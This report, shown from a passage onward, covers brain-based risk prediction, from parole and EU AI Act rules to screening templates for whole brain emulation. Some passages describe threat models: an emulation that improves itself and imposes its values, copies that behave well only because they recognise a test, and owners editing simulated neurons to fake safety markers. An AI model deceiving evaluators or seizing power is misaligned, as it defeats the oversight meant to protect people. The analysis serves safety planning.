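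The participants wanted brain data to be one part of a person's profile and never the deciding factor, with an expert available to explain what the data mean. One participant suggested an independent committee to check that patients who can't fully understand the consequences are choosing freely. The researchers call for guidelines before clinics start using the technology, and an international group named FORNEUROTECH aims to write some.

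The participants became somewhat more positive during the discussions, but this is weak evidence about what patients or the public would think. The researchers recruited them through their own professional networks and LinkedIn, so people interested in the subject were more likely to join. Only two of the 16 were experts by experience, although consent and coercion matter most to people in their position.

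### What the law says

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on assessing personality traits and characteristics (quoted in Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025). The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on it two days later.

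The EU AI Act's ban aims to have people judged on their actual behavior, not on an AI's prediction, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25*. The law firm Wiggin reports that the guidelines give the example of police predicting crime solely from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, which may be assumed to be illegal. The ban can also apply to private companies, for instance when they analyze data for the police.

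The EU AI Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or from personality traits and characteristics would very probably apply if a parole board relied only on a brain-based risk score. The guidelines' examples of personality traits and characteristics, as listed by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, include nationality, debt and number of children but don't mention the brain. The word "profiling" matters more. The Act takes its definition from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, where profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, including to predict his behavior. A program that reads a man's scan and returns his risk of crime does this.

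However, hardly anyone proposes using a scan alone, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban doesn't prohibit crime forecasting in general. Stevens & Bolton report that additional factors take a system outside the ban only if they are real, substantial and meaningful. A psychiatrist who examined the man, studied his conduct in prison and treated the scan as one piece of evidence would probably meet this requirement. A program that combined the scan with age and postcode probably wouldn't if an official signed the result without reading it. A model that combined a scan with past convictions would fall somewhere in between, because convictions record actual behavior but feeding them into an automated model is still profiling.

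Tools that fall outside the ban but help the authorities assess the risk of reoffending can still count as high-risk systems, which the Act permits under conditions such as testing and human oversight. The Act applies only to AI, so it doesn't cover a checklist that a psychologist adds up by hand, even if the checklist is less accurate.

International rules on brain data are broader and weaker. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Its provisions on protecting mental privacy and neural data don't bind governments, so a prisoner couldn't rely on them alone to stop a scan.

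Some countries and states have passed "neurorights" laws, which protect the brain and the data that come from it. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that its headset had collected from a former senator. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024. Those two laws regulate what businesses do with people's data, so they would do little to stop a state parole board from asking a prisoner to have a scan.

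## Screening the people whose brains would be emulated

A parole board has to decide about every prisoner who comes before it, but a team copying a human brain into software could turn away thousands of volunteers and accept one. This difference makes some weaknesses of brain measures matter less and others more.

### Why the choice of person matters

Anders Sandberg's *Can software suffer?* (2014) describes whole brain emulation as copying the functional structure of a nervous system into software. Researchers would start by scanning the brain of a particular person, the *template*, in great detail. Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* describes the goal as a copy so exact that it has the template's behavior, goals and voice.

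Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, the most advanced simulation of a whole organism is of a roundworm, and it reproduces basic movements but can't learn. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts the first human brain on a computer within the next few decades, while Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say it may never be feasible.

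The choice of template would matter because software is easy to copy. An employer who copied a dishonest clerk 10,000 times would have 10,000 dishonest clerks. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines a government copying one saved emulation billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police. The government would replace each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same file, so the staff's loyalties would not drift. Depending on the template and on who gave the orders, such a staff could protect a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

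A single emulation might also become very powerful. Shulman recounts a scenario from Nick Bostrom in which an emulation discovers how to make itself more intelligent, uses its new intelligence to improve itself again, and imposes objectionable values on everyone else.

Both scenarios assume cheap computing. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, at no more than about five times human speed. One percent of the world's AI chips in 2027 could run about 50 emulations. If those estimates are roughly right, large numbers of copies would have to wait until hardware became much cheaper. The first emulations would be a few very expensive workers, and the danger would come from people trusting them.

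### What has been written about choosing templates

The early technical work is about feasibility. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is a roadmap of the scanning and computing that emulation would require. The workshop behind the roadmap deliberately avoided the social and economic consequences, according to *Brain emulation roadmap*. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* treats emulation as one of two routes to machines more intelligent than people, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*.

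Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) explores a society in which emulations shape the economy and politics because they outcompete biological people. Buyers in such a market would want productive templates, whether or not they were safe. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine productivity with suitable values and an unusual view of personal identity. If a copy doesn't mind being deleted because other copies will carry on its projects, its owner can save it at its most alert, use it for an hour and start again from the saved version. This selection process would not screen out a ruthless person who was good at the job.

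Shulman suggests shaping the first emulations through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation", but he doesn't say how to select the people. Althaus and Baumann (2020) make the most direct proposal in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They think it would be crucial to screen candidates for malevolence, especially the first people to be emulated. By malevolence they mean high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating people for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They hope that brain measures such as EEG and functional MRI could detect these traits in people who would lie in an interview.

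Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, tentatively suggest that emulation may be safer if researchers can scan brains before they fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. They also think emulation would be more dangerous if computing power were easy to steal. Screening the official templates would then give little protection against a dangerous emulation that somebody else had made and could run on stolen computers.

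No study has tested any way of screening templates. The rest of this section reasons from the research on prisoners, patients and employees.

### How this differs from parole

Wrongly rejecting a safe volunteer matters much less than wrongly keeping a man in prison, because an emulation project can usually take someone else, while the prisoner loses years of his life. Missing a dangerous person matters much more than it does in parole decisions, since the project might copy that person many times. The threshold used for parole, *c* / (*b* + *c*), applies here too. If accepting a dangerous template does 1,000 times as much harm as rejecting a safe one, the project should reject anyone with a risk above about 0.1 percent.

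Rejection could still hurt some volunteers. The scanning methods now envisioned destroy the brain, so volunteers may be old or dying, and some may see a copy as their only chance of surviving in any form. Being told they had failed a test for malevolence would also be unpleasant, even if the result stayed private.

The cost of MRI screening matters less here than it does for a prison. The 2026 memo estimates that scanning a human brain for emulation would cost roughly a billion dollars. If an ordinary MRI session cost $1,000, scanning 10,000 volunteers would add $10 million, or about 1 percent of that amount. A gain in accuracy too small to justify MRI scans for a parole board might therefore justify them here.

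The existing predictors would do worse, though. If none of the volunteers has a criminal record, that predictor can't distinguish between them at all. Age would help less too if most volunteers were of similar age. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. If a predictor has a correlation of *r* with an outcome in the general population, and its standard deviation among the volunteers is only a fraction *u* of its usual size, the correlation among the volunteers is roughly

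*u* × *r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*² × *r*²)

A correlation of 0.40 falls to about 0.21 if the volunteers vary half as much as other people. Correlations for brain measures would also shrink if the measures are correlated with whatever kept the volunteers out of prison.

The biggest difference is the behavior to be predicted. Predicting rearrest would be of little use to an emulation project, because the danger is that an emulation with great power would deceive people or abuse its position. Researchers have no outcome data for this. Police forces offer the nearest substitute I can think of, because some run covert integrity tests, in which officers face a chance to behave dishonestly without knowing it's a test. If 2,000 recruits had brain scans and 5 percent later failed such a test, researchers would have 100 cases, about twice as many as in the 2013 prison study. Even then, a scan that predicted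 who would steal from a planted wallet might not predict who would try to seize power.

### Ten thousand volunteers

Suppose 10,000 people volunteer and 1 percent of them are dangerous. A test with 75 percent sensitivity and specificity, as in the parole examples, gives these results.

| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 100 | 9,900 |
| Rejected | 75 | 2,475 |
| Passed | 25 | 7,425 |

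Screening lowers the share of dangerous people from 1 percent to about 0.34 percent (25 of the 7,450 people accepted). Only about 3 percent of the people rejected are dangerous, which would be unacceptable if the test decided whom to imprison but is tolerable here. The reduction is worthwhile, but 0.34 percent is still more than three times the limit of 0.1 percent.

Because the project needs so few people, it could use a much stricter cutoff. If scores follow a normal distribution in both groups, a cutoff that only the best-scoring 10 percent of safe volunteers meet would pass 990 safe volunteers and, on average, less than half of one dangerous person. About 0.04 percent of those who pass, or one in 2,300, would be dangerous. This is the best case for screening templates, since a mediocre test looks very good when the tester can reject nine people in ten.

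But the calculation depends on the shape of the extreme tail of the distribution, which nobody has measured. It also holds only if people don't cheat. If a test is easy to fake, the highest scorers may be the best fakers, and a stricter cutoff would then raise their share of the people selected.

The risk also depends on the number of templates. If the project picked ten people at random from the unscreened volunteers, it would have a 9.6 percent chance of including at least one dangerous person. Picking ten from the 7,450 who passed the first test would reduce this to 3.3 percent. Picking one person from that group would reduce it to 0.34 percent, but if that person was dangerous, every emulation would be too. With ten templates, a bad choice is more likely, but the other nine could notice it and object. I expect several templates to be safer as long as no emulation could take over alone.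 If one could, fewer templates would be better.

### Accuracy on prisoners and accuracy on volunteers

The 75 percent figure overstated the test's accuracy even for prisoners, and the test would probably be less accurate for volunteers.

Dangerous volunteers would probably look more like ordinary people than violent prisoners do. Suppose researchers build a test by comparing offenders with healthy people, but the average gap between dangerous and safe volunteers is half as large. With the same cutoff, the test would still pass 75 percent of the safe volunteers but catch only 50 of the 100 dangerous ones. The dangerous share of those who pass would fall only to 0.67 percent.

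The test may also measure the wrong trait. Most brain research on rearrest concerns impulsiveness and poor control, which belong to factor 2 of the PCL-R. Althaus and Baumann argue that someone who scores high on factor 1 (manipulativeness, grandiosity, lack of guilt) and low on factor 2 is probably more dangerous in power than someone who scores high on both, because self-control helps them avoid detection. They also point out that diagnosed people are unrepresentative of the most dangerous ones, since doctors usually diagnose people who commit crimes or whose lives go badly wrong. A brain model trained on diagnosed psychopaths would therefore be fitted to the unsuccessful ones.

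Screening with a marker of poor self-control could therefore increase the proportion of dangerous people. If careful, manipulative people have unusually good self-control, the test might pass 90 of the 100 dangerous volunteers but only 75 percent of the safe ones. Dangerous people would then make up 1.2 percent of those who pass, up from 1 percent of all volunteers.

The most relevant brain result so far is probably from Radecki and colleagues' study of 804 prisoners, in which cortical surface area explained about 8 percent of the variation in factor 1. Suppose the dangerous volunteers are the 1 percent with the highest factor 1 scores, and the project rejects the quarter of volunteers whose surface area looks most psychopathic. If the relationship were the same as in prison, this would reject about 53 percent of the dangerous volunteers and reduce their share of the remaining pool to about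 0.63 percent. I doubt it would be the same. The findings on surface area point in opposite directions inside and outside prison, so the project wouldn't know whether to reject people with large or small surface areas.

### When a second test helps

Adding a second test with the same accuracy, whose errors were independent of the first's, would reduce the 25 dangerous people who passed to about six, among roughly 5,570 safe ones. About 0.11 percent of the people who passed both tests would then be dangerous, which is close to the limit.

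But tests often make mistakes about the same people. A calm, charming volunteer might do well in an interview and get excellent references for the same reason. Suppose the second test passes 15 of the remaining 25 dangerous people and 85 percent of the remaining safe ones. The share of dangerous people among those who pass falls only from 0.34 to 0.24 percent. If the second test repeats the first test's mistakes exactly, the share doesn't fall at all.

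A commenter on the online post *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* suggests combining several measures whose errors don't overlap, and gives the example of epilepsy, where EEG and functional MRI together seem much more useful for diagnosis than either alone. This is the strongest argument for including a brain measure, because even a scan with low accuracy might be useful if it fails on different people from an interview. Researchers could check this by giving the same people both tests and comparing the mistakes, but they would first need a reliable way to tell which people are dangerous.

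### How a volunteer could fake each test

A prisoner may fool an assessor even when the assessor knows his record. An assessor screening volunteers for emulation would have no such record to check their answers against, and a manipulative volunteer would have a strong motive to pass the screening.

| Method | How someone could cheat | What makes cheating harder |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Choose the flattering answers | Questions that force a choice between equally attractive answers |
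| Interview | Lie and rehearse | Checking the story with other people |
| References and peer ratings | Charm, bribe or frighten the people who give them | Anonymity, and asking people the volunteer didn't suggest |
| Background check | Leave few traces | Talking to former spouses, colleagues and neighbors |
| Long observation | Behave well until there is more to gain | Covert tests at unpredictable times |
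| Brain or body measures | Ignore the task, move, or change one's breathing | Measures of fast, involuntary responses |

Character references may be more useful than they seem. One commenter on the post says that people with malevolent traits often can't stay undiscovered for long and have to keep changing their social circles. A project could look for that pattern by talking to people from every period of a volunteer's life. Another commenter partly agrees but warns that people may be afraid to criticize someone powerful and that a narcissist's devoted followers can outweigh his critics.

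Long observation seems to me the most informative of these methods because it records what a person does. But most people have never held much power, so we can learn little from their past about how they would use it. A project could prefer volunteers who have held power over others, such as judges, commanders or the heads of large charities, and ask the people who worked under them how they used it.

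Shulman and Salamon would also observe the copies. A project could repeatedly start an emulation from the same saved state, put it in staged situations, and see what it does, which no employer can do with a human candidate. But the tests could begin only after the scan had destroyed the template's brain, and the copies might be able to suffer. Bradley and Saad count mistreating AI systems that deserve moral consideration as one of two dangers that AI development should avoid, and putting copies through thousands of staged crises could be mistreatment of this kind.

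Measures that are hard to fake may not be better overall. William McAuliffe, whose doctoral research was on reducing the effect of self-presentation on such tests, comments on the post that they are also much noisier. He thinks the easily faked measures tend to be more useful for predictions about individuals, despite their biases. His point probably holds for ordinary hiring, but it is weaker for choosing whose brains to emulate, because a questionnaire that works for most people could fail with the few whom the project most needs to screen out.

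The commenter who favors combining tests prefers measures of fast responses, such as changes in pupil size or the startle blink, to a distressing picture. Heart rate and sweating are less promising because people can partly control them, for instance by breathing faster. The commenter rules out using structural scans alone, expecting too few of their warnings to be right. This isn't a serious objection when screening templates, because false warnings do little harm, but missing half of the dangerous people would be a serious problem.

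### The polygraph as a precedent

The closest well-studied parallel is the use of polygraphs, or lie detectors, to screen employees in sensitive jobs. An examiner first interviews the employee, then asks questions while a machine records bodily responses. Like a brain measure, the machine is meant to provide information that the person can't easily control. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the evidence for screening large numbers of government employees and calls it "scanty and scientifically weak".

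The polygraph works better in criminal investigations than in screening. According to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), it can distinguish lies from truth about a specific, known event at rates well above chance, though far from perfectly. In screening there is no such event, so an examiner has to ask whether an employee has ever broken security rules, and the two may disagree about what counts. The National Research Council found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging the answers. Screening people before hiring them is harder still, because the examiner must infer what they will do later. Template screening would have both problems, since no one can check the answer to a question like "Would you abuse power?"

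Screening for a rare trait also flags many people who don't have it. The post on measuring malevolence cites an accuracy of 77 to 95 percent for the polygraph. Even at 95 percent, testing 10,000 employees of whom ten were spies would flag nine or ten spies and about 500 innocent people. An agency can't dismiss or investigate 500 loyal employees every time it tests its staff, so it faces pressure to set a lenient cutoff and let more spies through. An emulation project could turn the 500 away, so in this respect it could make better use of an inaccurate test than the government could.

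Brain screening would still carry the other danger that the committee described. Its chairman, Fienberg, warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to neglect other safeguards, such as periodic security reviews, CBS News reported. A project that trusted its brain scans might likewise give an emulation more power or fewer checks than it otherwise would. The project would be safer without the scan if the added harm from a dangerous template outweighed the reduced chance of choosing one.

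The people in charge may also misuse the test, so screening can protect against dangerous volunteers only if the people running it can be trusted. Althaus and Baumann worry that governments could falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. A ruler choosing templates for a police force could use accurate tests to pick the most obedient people, or insist on being the template himself.

In September 2003, the deputy secretary of the U.S. Department of Energy recommended cutting mandatory polygraph screening from more than 20,000 people to about 4,500, those with regular access to the most sensitive information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2003). In February 2009, the Congressional Research Service still listed eliminating the screening among the options for Congress. A first emulation project would have far fewer people to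 examine, perhaps ten finalists, and could spend months on each, interviewing the people who had worked under them.

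## Whether the markers would keep their meaning in an emulated brain

Screening a template means testing a living person, whose results researchers can compare with those of other living people. A project might also want to test the emulation, to check that the copying went well or that several years of work haven't changed it. An assessor would then have to decide what counts as blood flow, a heartbeat or a brain volume in software, and whether the resulting number still predicts anything.

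Such a test is a long way off, because researchers have only partial models of much smaller brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that models of the whole adult fruit fly brain have correctly predicted how some feeding and grooming circuits respond. The startup Eon Systems claims to have connected a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body, but it had not released that part of the work when it made the claim (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). After the release of a newer fly wiring map led to a wave of online demonstrations, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A simulation of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain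 and It's Wildly Realistic*), but it draws on general databases of mouse cells and connections, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole brain.

### What would correspond to each marker

Functional MRI measures blood oxygen. Zanichelli and colleagues focus on what researchers most often consider necessary for an emulation: the electrical activity of single neurons, the connections between them, and molecular data that distinguish types of cells and synapses. Blood vessels aren't on that list, so an emulation might think and act without any blood flow to scan.

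The makers of an emulated brain could produce an artificial scan by applying a standard blood-response curve to the simulated firing. Allen and colleagues used such a curve to analyze the women's scans. In it, the blood response peaks about six seconds after a burst of brain activity. But the real curve differs from person to person, depending on their blood vessels, age and medication. If scans predict rearrest partly because years of drug use have affected the prisoners' blood vessels, the artificial scan would lose that information.

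An AI model planned at Stanford University could present the reverse problem, producing a realistic scan signal without simulating any neurons. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers intend to train the model on about 14,000 hours of functional MRI and magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, from roughly 100 people. An ACC reading from it would be a prediction of what a scanner would show, based on those volunteers' data.

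Error-monitoring activity would be easy to compute in a detailed emulation but hard to interpret. The New Mexico studies measured a sphere of about 11.5 cubic centimeters. If half of it is gray matter as dense as the mapped human sample (about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimeter), it contains some 90 million neurons. The scanner reduces all their activity to one number, while an emulation's operators could count every impulse. If they found that firing rose by 4 percent after a mistake, they would have no norms to show whether that is high or low, and they couldn't use the published hazard ratios, which apply to units of signal from one type of scanner.

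Engineers would also have to choose which error signal to imitate. In the study by Steele and colleagues, a strong response to errors went with lower risk when measured in the scanner but with higher risk when measured by scalp recordings. A score that engineers calculated directly from simulated neurons might behave like either signal or like neither.

Measuring heart rate and skin conductance in an emulation would require a simulated body, which somebody would have to design. If the designers gave every emulation the same standard heart, differences between templates that came from their hearts or fitness would disappear. If they could set the resting rate to any value, a reading of 58 beats per minute would mostly reflect their choice. They could instead record the simulated nerve cells that slow the heart or activate the sweat glands, but the cohort studies measured pulses, not nerve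 signals. The choice of body might also change behavior. If the stimulation-seeking theory is right and low arousal feels unpleasant, an emulation whose simulated body produced higher arousal might take fewer risks than its template did.

Brain volume and brain age have a different problem, because they describe the template's tissue at the moment of scanning. An emulation has no volume of its own. Its operators could look up the template's value, but it would be the same for every copy, however long the copy had run and whatever anyone had done to it. An emulation of a 60-year-old would still have the brain age of the original scan after another 30 years of experience. These measures might help operators choose a template.

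### When the same score means something else

Psychologists use the term *measurement invariance* for the requirement that a score mean the same thing in two populations. Two people with the same amount of a trait should get the same score on average, whichever population they belong to. In the simplest version,

*score = a + b × trait + random error*

and the test is invariant if *a*, *b* and the typical size of the error are the same in both populations.

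Suppose a test of self-control has *a* = 20 and *b* = 5 in humans, and a project accepts anyone who scores at least 50, so a person needs a self-control level of 6 to pass. The table shows what could happen if the test worked differently in emulations.

| Population | *a* | *b* | Score at level 4 | Score at level 6 | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20 | 5 | 40 | 50 | Level 6 and above |
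| Emulations, scores shifted | 30 | 5 | 50 | 60 | Level 4 and above |
| Emulations, weaker link | 20 | 2.5 | 30 | 35 | Level 12 and above |
| Emulations, link reversed | 80 | −5 | 60 | 50 | Level 6 and below |

In the last case, the project would accept exactly the emulations it wanted to avoid. The project also could not discover the problem from the scores alone. If emulations averaged ten points more than humans, the test might be adding ten points to every emulation's score, or the emulations might really have more self-control because the project had chosen careful people as templates.

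A forecast also requires the trait to lead to the same behavior in both populations. The reversal of the ACC result between men and women could have come from a failure at either step. The score may have reflected something different in women, or it may have reflected the same thing but led to rearrest differently. The reversal could also be at least partly chance. Suppose an emulation's score is two units above average, and the units are comparable. Its hazard of rearrest for a nonviolent crime would be about a sixth of the average using the hazard ratio of 0.41 from the 2013 study of men, but almost twice the average using the women's ratio of 1.40. Nobody would know which ratio to use for an emulation, even one of a man.

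Error signals vary between human groups in other ways too. Allen and colleagues cite scanner studies in which women mostly had stronger activity than men after failing to hold back a response. Scalp recordings in *Gender influences on brain responses to errors and post-error adjustments* showed the opposite, with larger error signals in men. *Neurocognitive predictors of treatment completion and daytime activities at follow-up* describes two studies in which offenders had a normal early error signal and a weak later one. It also describes a study in which young adults with multiple problems had a weak early signal and a normal later one. Emulated brains would probably differ from these people's brains far more than those brains differ from each other.

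### Preserved disposition and preserved marker

A marker could stop working in an emulation that keeps its template's character, or keep working in one that loses it. Suppose a weak ACC response to errors really does go with impulsiveness in men, and a project emulates an impulsive man.

| | Marker still tracks disposition | Marker no longer tracks disposition |
|---|---|---|
| **Disposition kept** | The emulation is as impulsive as he was, and its simulated ACC responds as weakly to errors | The emulation is as impulsive as he was, but the assessor measures its heart rate, and every emulation has the same standard heart |
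| **Disposition changed** | An engineer alters the simulated dopamine system, the emulation becomes more cautious, and its ACC response gets stronger | After the same alteration, the assessor consults the template's brain volume, which hasn't changed |

An assessor who sees only the reading can't tell which of these cases applies. If it matches the template's reading, the man's character may have survived or the marker may be unable to change, and if it differs, he may have changed or his new heart may simply work differently. The worst outcome is an emulation that has become more dangerous while its marker still indicates low risk.

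Checking that the emulation behaves like its template would help, but it wouldn't show that the marker still works. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a roundworm's wiring map to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the signals from the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. The researchers call the hybrid biologically meaningless. A reading from its worm neurons would reveal nothing about how flies control their legs, because the trained network supplied much of the control.

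Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention. Similarly, a simulated person could pass an interview without having an error-monitoring system to measure. Markers measured inside the system therefore make sense only for an emulation.

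### What could break the link

*Errors in the emulation* are the most obvious threat. Mineault explains that a wiring map records how many synapses connect two neurons but not the exact strength or delay of those synapses, or the electrical properties of the cells. One influential fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, gives every neuron the same properties and multiplies all the connections by one constant. It still reproduced some simple responses. But genetically identical flies differ in habits that last for days, such as a tendency to turn left or right. If a fly's habit depends on details that the model ignores, an emulation of that fly could feed and groom normally and still lose the habit.

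The same could happen to traits that matter for violence. Current models largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signaling that adjusts how whole circuits behave. The men in the Dutch family with the MAOA mutation lacked an enzyme that helps regulate these signaling chemicals. An emulation that copied one man's wiring but used standard brain chemistry might be less aggressive than he was, or behave in a way nobody had seen before. The Asimov Press essay on emulation acknowledges that researchers don't yet understand how the firing of neurons relates to personality, so they can't say which details are safe to leave out.

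Engineers will have to estimate many of the emulation's parameters. If they do this by adjusting the emulation until its anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) response matches the one measured when the original person was scanned, the match will no longer be independent evidence that the emulation is accurate. To get independent evidence, they would need to set aside some of the person's measurements and use them only for checking.

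A new environment could also change what a marker predicts. Most of the New Mexico men had been dependent on drugs, and after prison they had to find work and avoid old friends. An emulation in an office simulation would encounter neither drugs nor police. Whatever linked a weak error signal to rearrest might have no equivalent there, even if the emulation were perfect.

If an emulation ran five times as fast as a person, a letter shown for a quarter of a second would seem to last more than a second, and the go/no-go task would become much easier. Testers would have to speed up the task to match. They would also have to rescale the forecast, because the emulation would experience the 2013 study's average follow-up of 34.5 months in about seven calendar months. A copy that ran at that speed for 20 years would add 100 years of experience to its template's life, and no cohort study has followed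 anyone for that long after they reached adulthood.

Finally, if buyers or regulators relied on the ACC response, an emulation's owner could edit the simulated neurons to react more strongly to mistakes without changing the emulation's later behavior. An owner with access to the software could produce any reading, which no prisoner in a scanner can do. An outside inspector would need to test a copy and confirm that it matched the version in use.

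### Why an emulation might be easier to assess

Some weaknesses of human brain measures would disappear in an emulation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method can record more than 90 percent of the individual neurons in any animal's brain at the same time, while an emulation's operators could in principle record all of them. Each test could also start from the same saved state, so the emulation would not get tired or learn the task from one test to the next.

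Repeated tests would make individual scores much more reliable. If a single test has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* tests has a reliability of

*k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

provided that the tests' random errors are independent. If one go/no-go session had a reliability of only 0.4, ten sessions would have a reliability of 0.87. The women in New Mexico made 8.45 errors each on average, while 1,000 copies of one woman's emulation would make about 8,450.

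The 1,000 copies of the emulation would need to be tested under slightly different conditions. If the emulation is fully deterministic and every copy sees the same letters at the same moments, all the copies will make the same mistakes, and the testers will learn no more than they would from one. The testers could vary the order of the letters. They would also need states saved on different days, because testing even 1,000 copies from one bad morning would underestimate how well the person usually performs.

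Copies also make controlled experiments possible. Aharoni and colleagues suspected that a weak error signal keeps people from learning from their mistakes, but they couldn't test this by weakening the signal in half of their prisoners. Researchers could weaken it in 500 copies of an emulation, leave another 500 alone, and compare their behavior. This would show whether the signal causes the behavior, at least in that emulation.

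Testing one emulation doesn't show how emulations differ from each other. In *Gender influences on brain responses to errors*, a larger early error signal predicted that a person would slow down on the next trial, but people with larger average signals did not slow down more than others. Researchers who tested one emulation thousands of times might find that its error signal perfectly predicted its caution, and wrongly conclude that an emulation with a stronger signal must be more careful.

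### The data it would take

To test whether a marker separates safe emulations from dangerous ones, researchers would need emulations of many different people. Ten thousand copies of one template would still count as one person. Suppose the marker correlates at 0.5 with misconduct in a sample of ten templates. The 95 percent interval would be about −0.19 to 0.86, so the true relationship might be strong or might not exist. With 200 templates, the interval would be about 0.39 to 0.60. If scanning each brain cost a billion dollars, as the 2026 memo on emulation estimates, 200 templates would cost $200 billion.

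Researchers could start with animals. They could measure the turning habits of 50 flies, map and emulate each fly's brain, and see whether the emulations turn the same way. Before mapping the brains, they could also record some of each fly's neurons, to check whether a brain marker that predicted turning in the living flies still predicts it in their emulations. Recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per mapped neuron. At that price, mapping the 140,000 neurons of one fly brain would cost about $14 million, and mapping 50 brains would cost about $700 million. The price has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm map, so it may well fall further.

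Researchers would want each template's brain scans, scalp recordings, heart rate and history from before the destructive scan, and the equivalent measurements from its emulation. They would also need to observe how the emulations behaved when they could lie, steal or abuse authority. Serious misconduct would probably be rare. If 1 percent of templates produced dangerous emulations, it would take about 10,000 templates to find 100 of them, so early studies would have to rely on smaller offenses. Researchers would have to recheck the calibration after a major software update or edit.

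Good outcome data might make the marker unnecessary. If a project gave 1,000 copies of an emulation a chance to embezzle money and 30 took it, the project would know that the risk in that situation was about 3 percent, give or take a point. Parole boards have never had such a direct measurement, and a reading from the simulated ACC would add little to it. The reading could still be useful if the emulation behaved well because it recognized the test. But to calibrate a marker for that, researchers would need records of emulations that passed their tests and later did harm.
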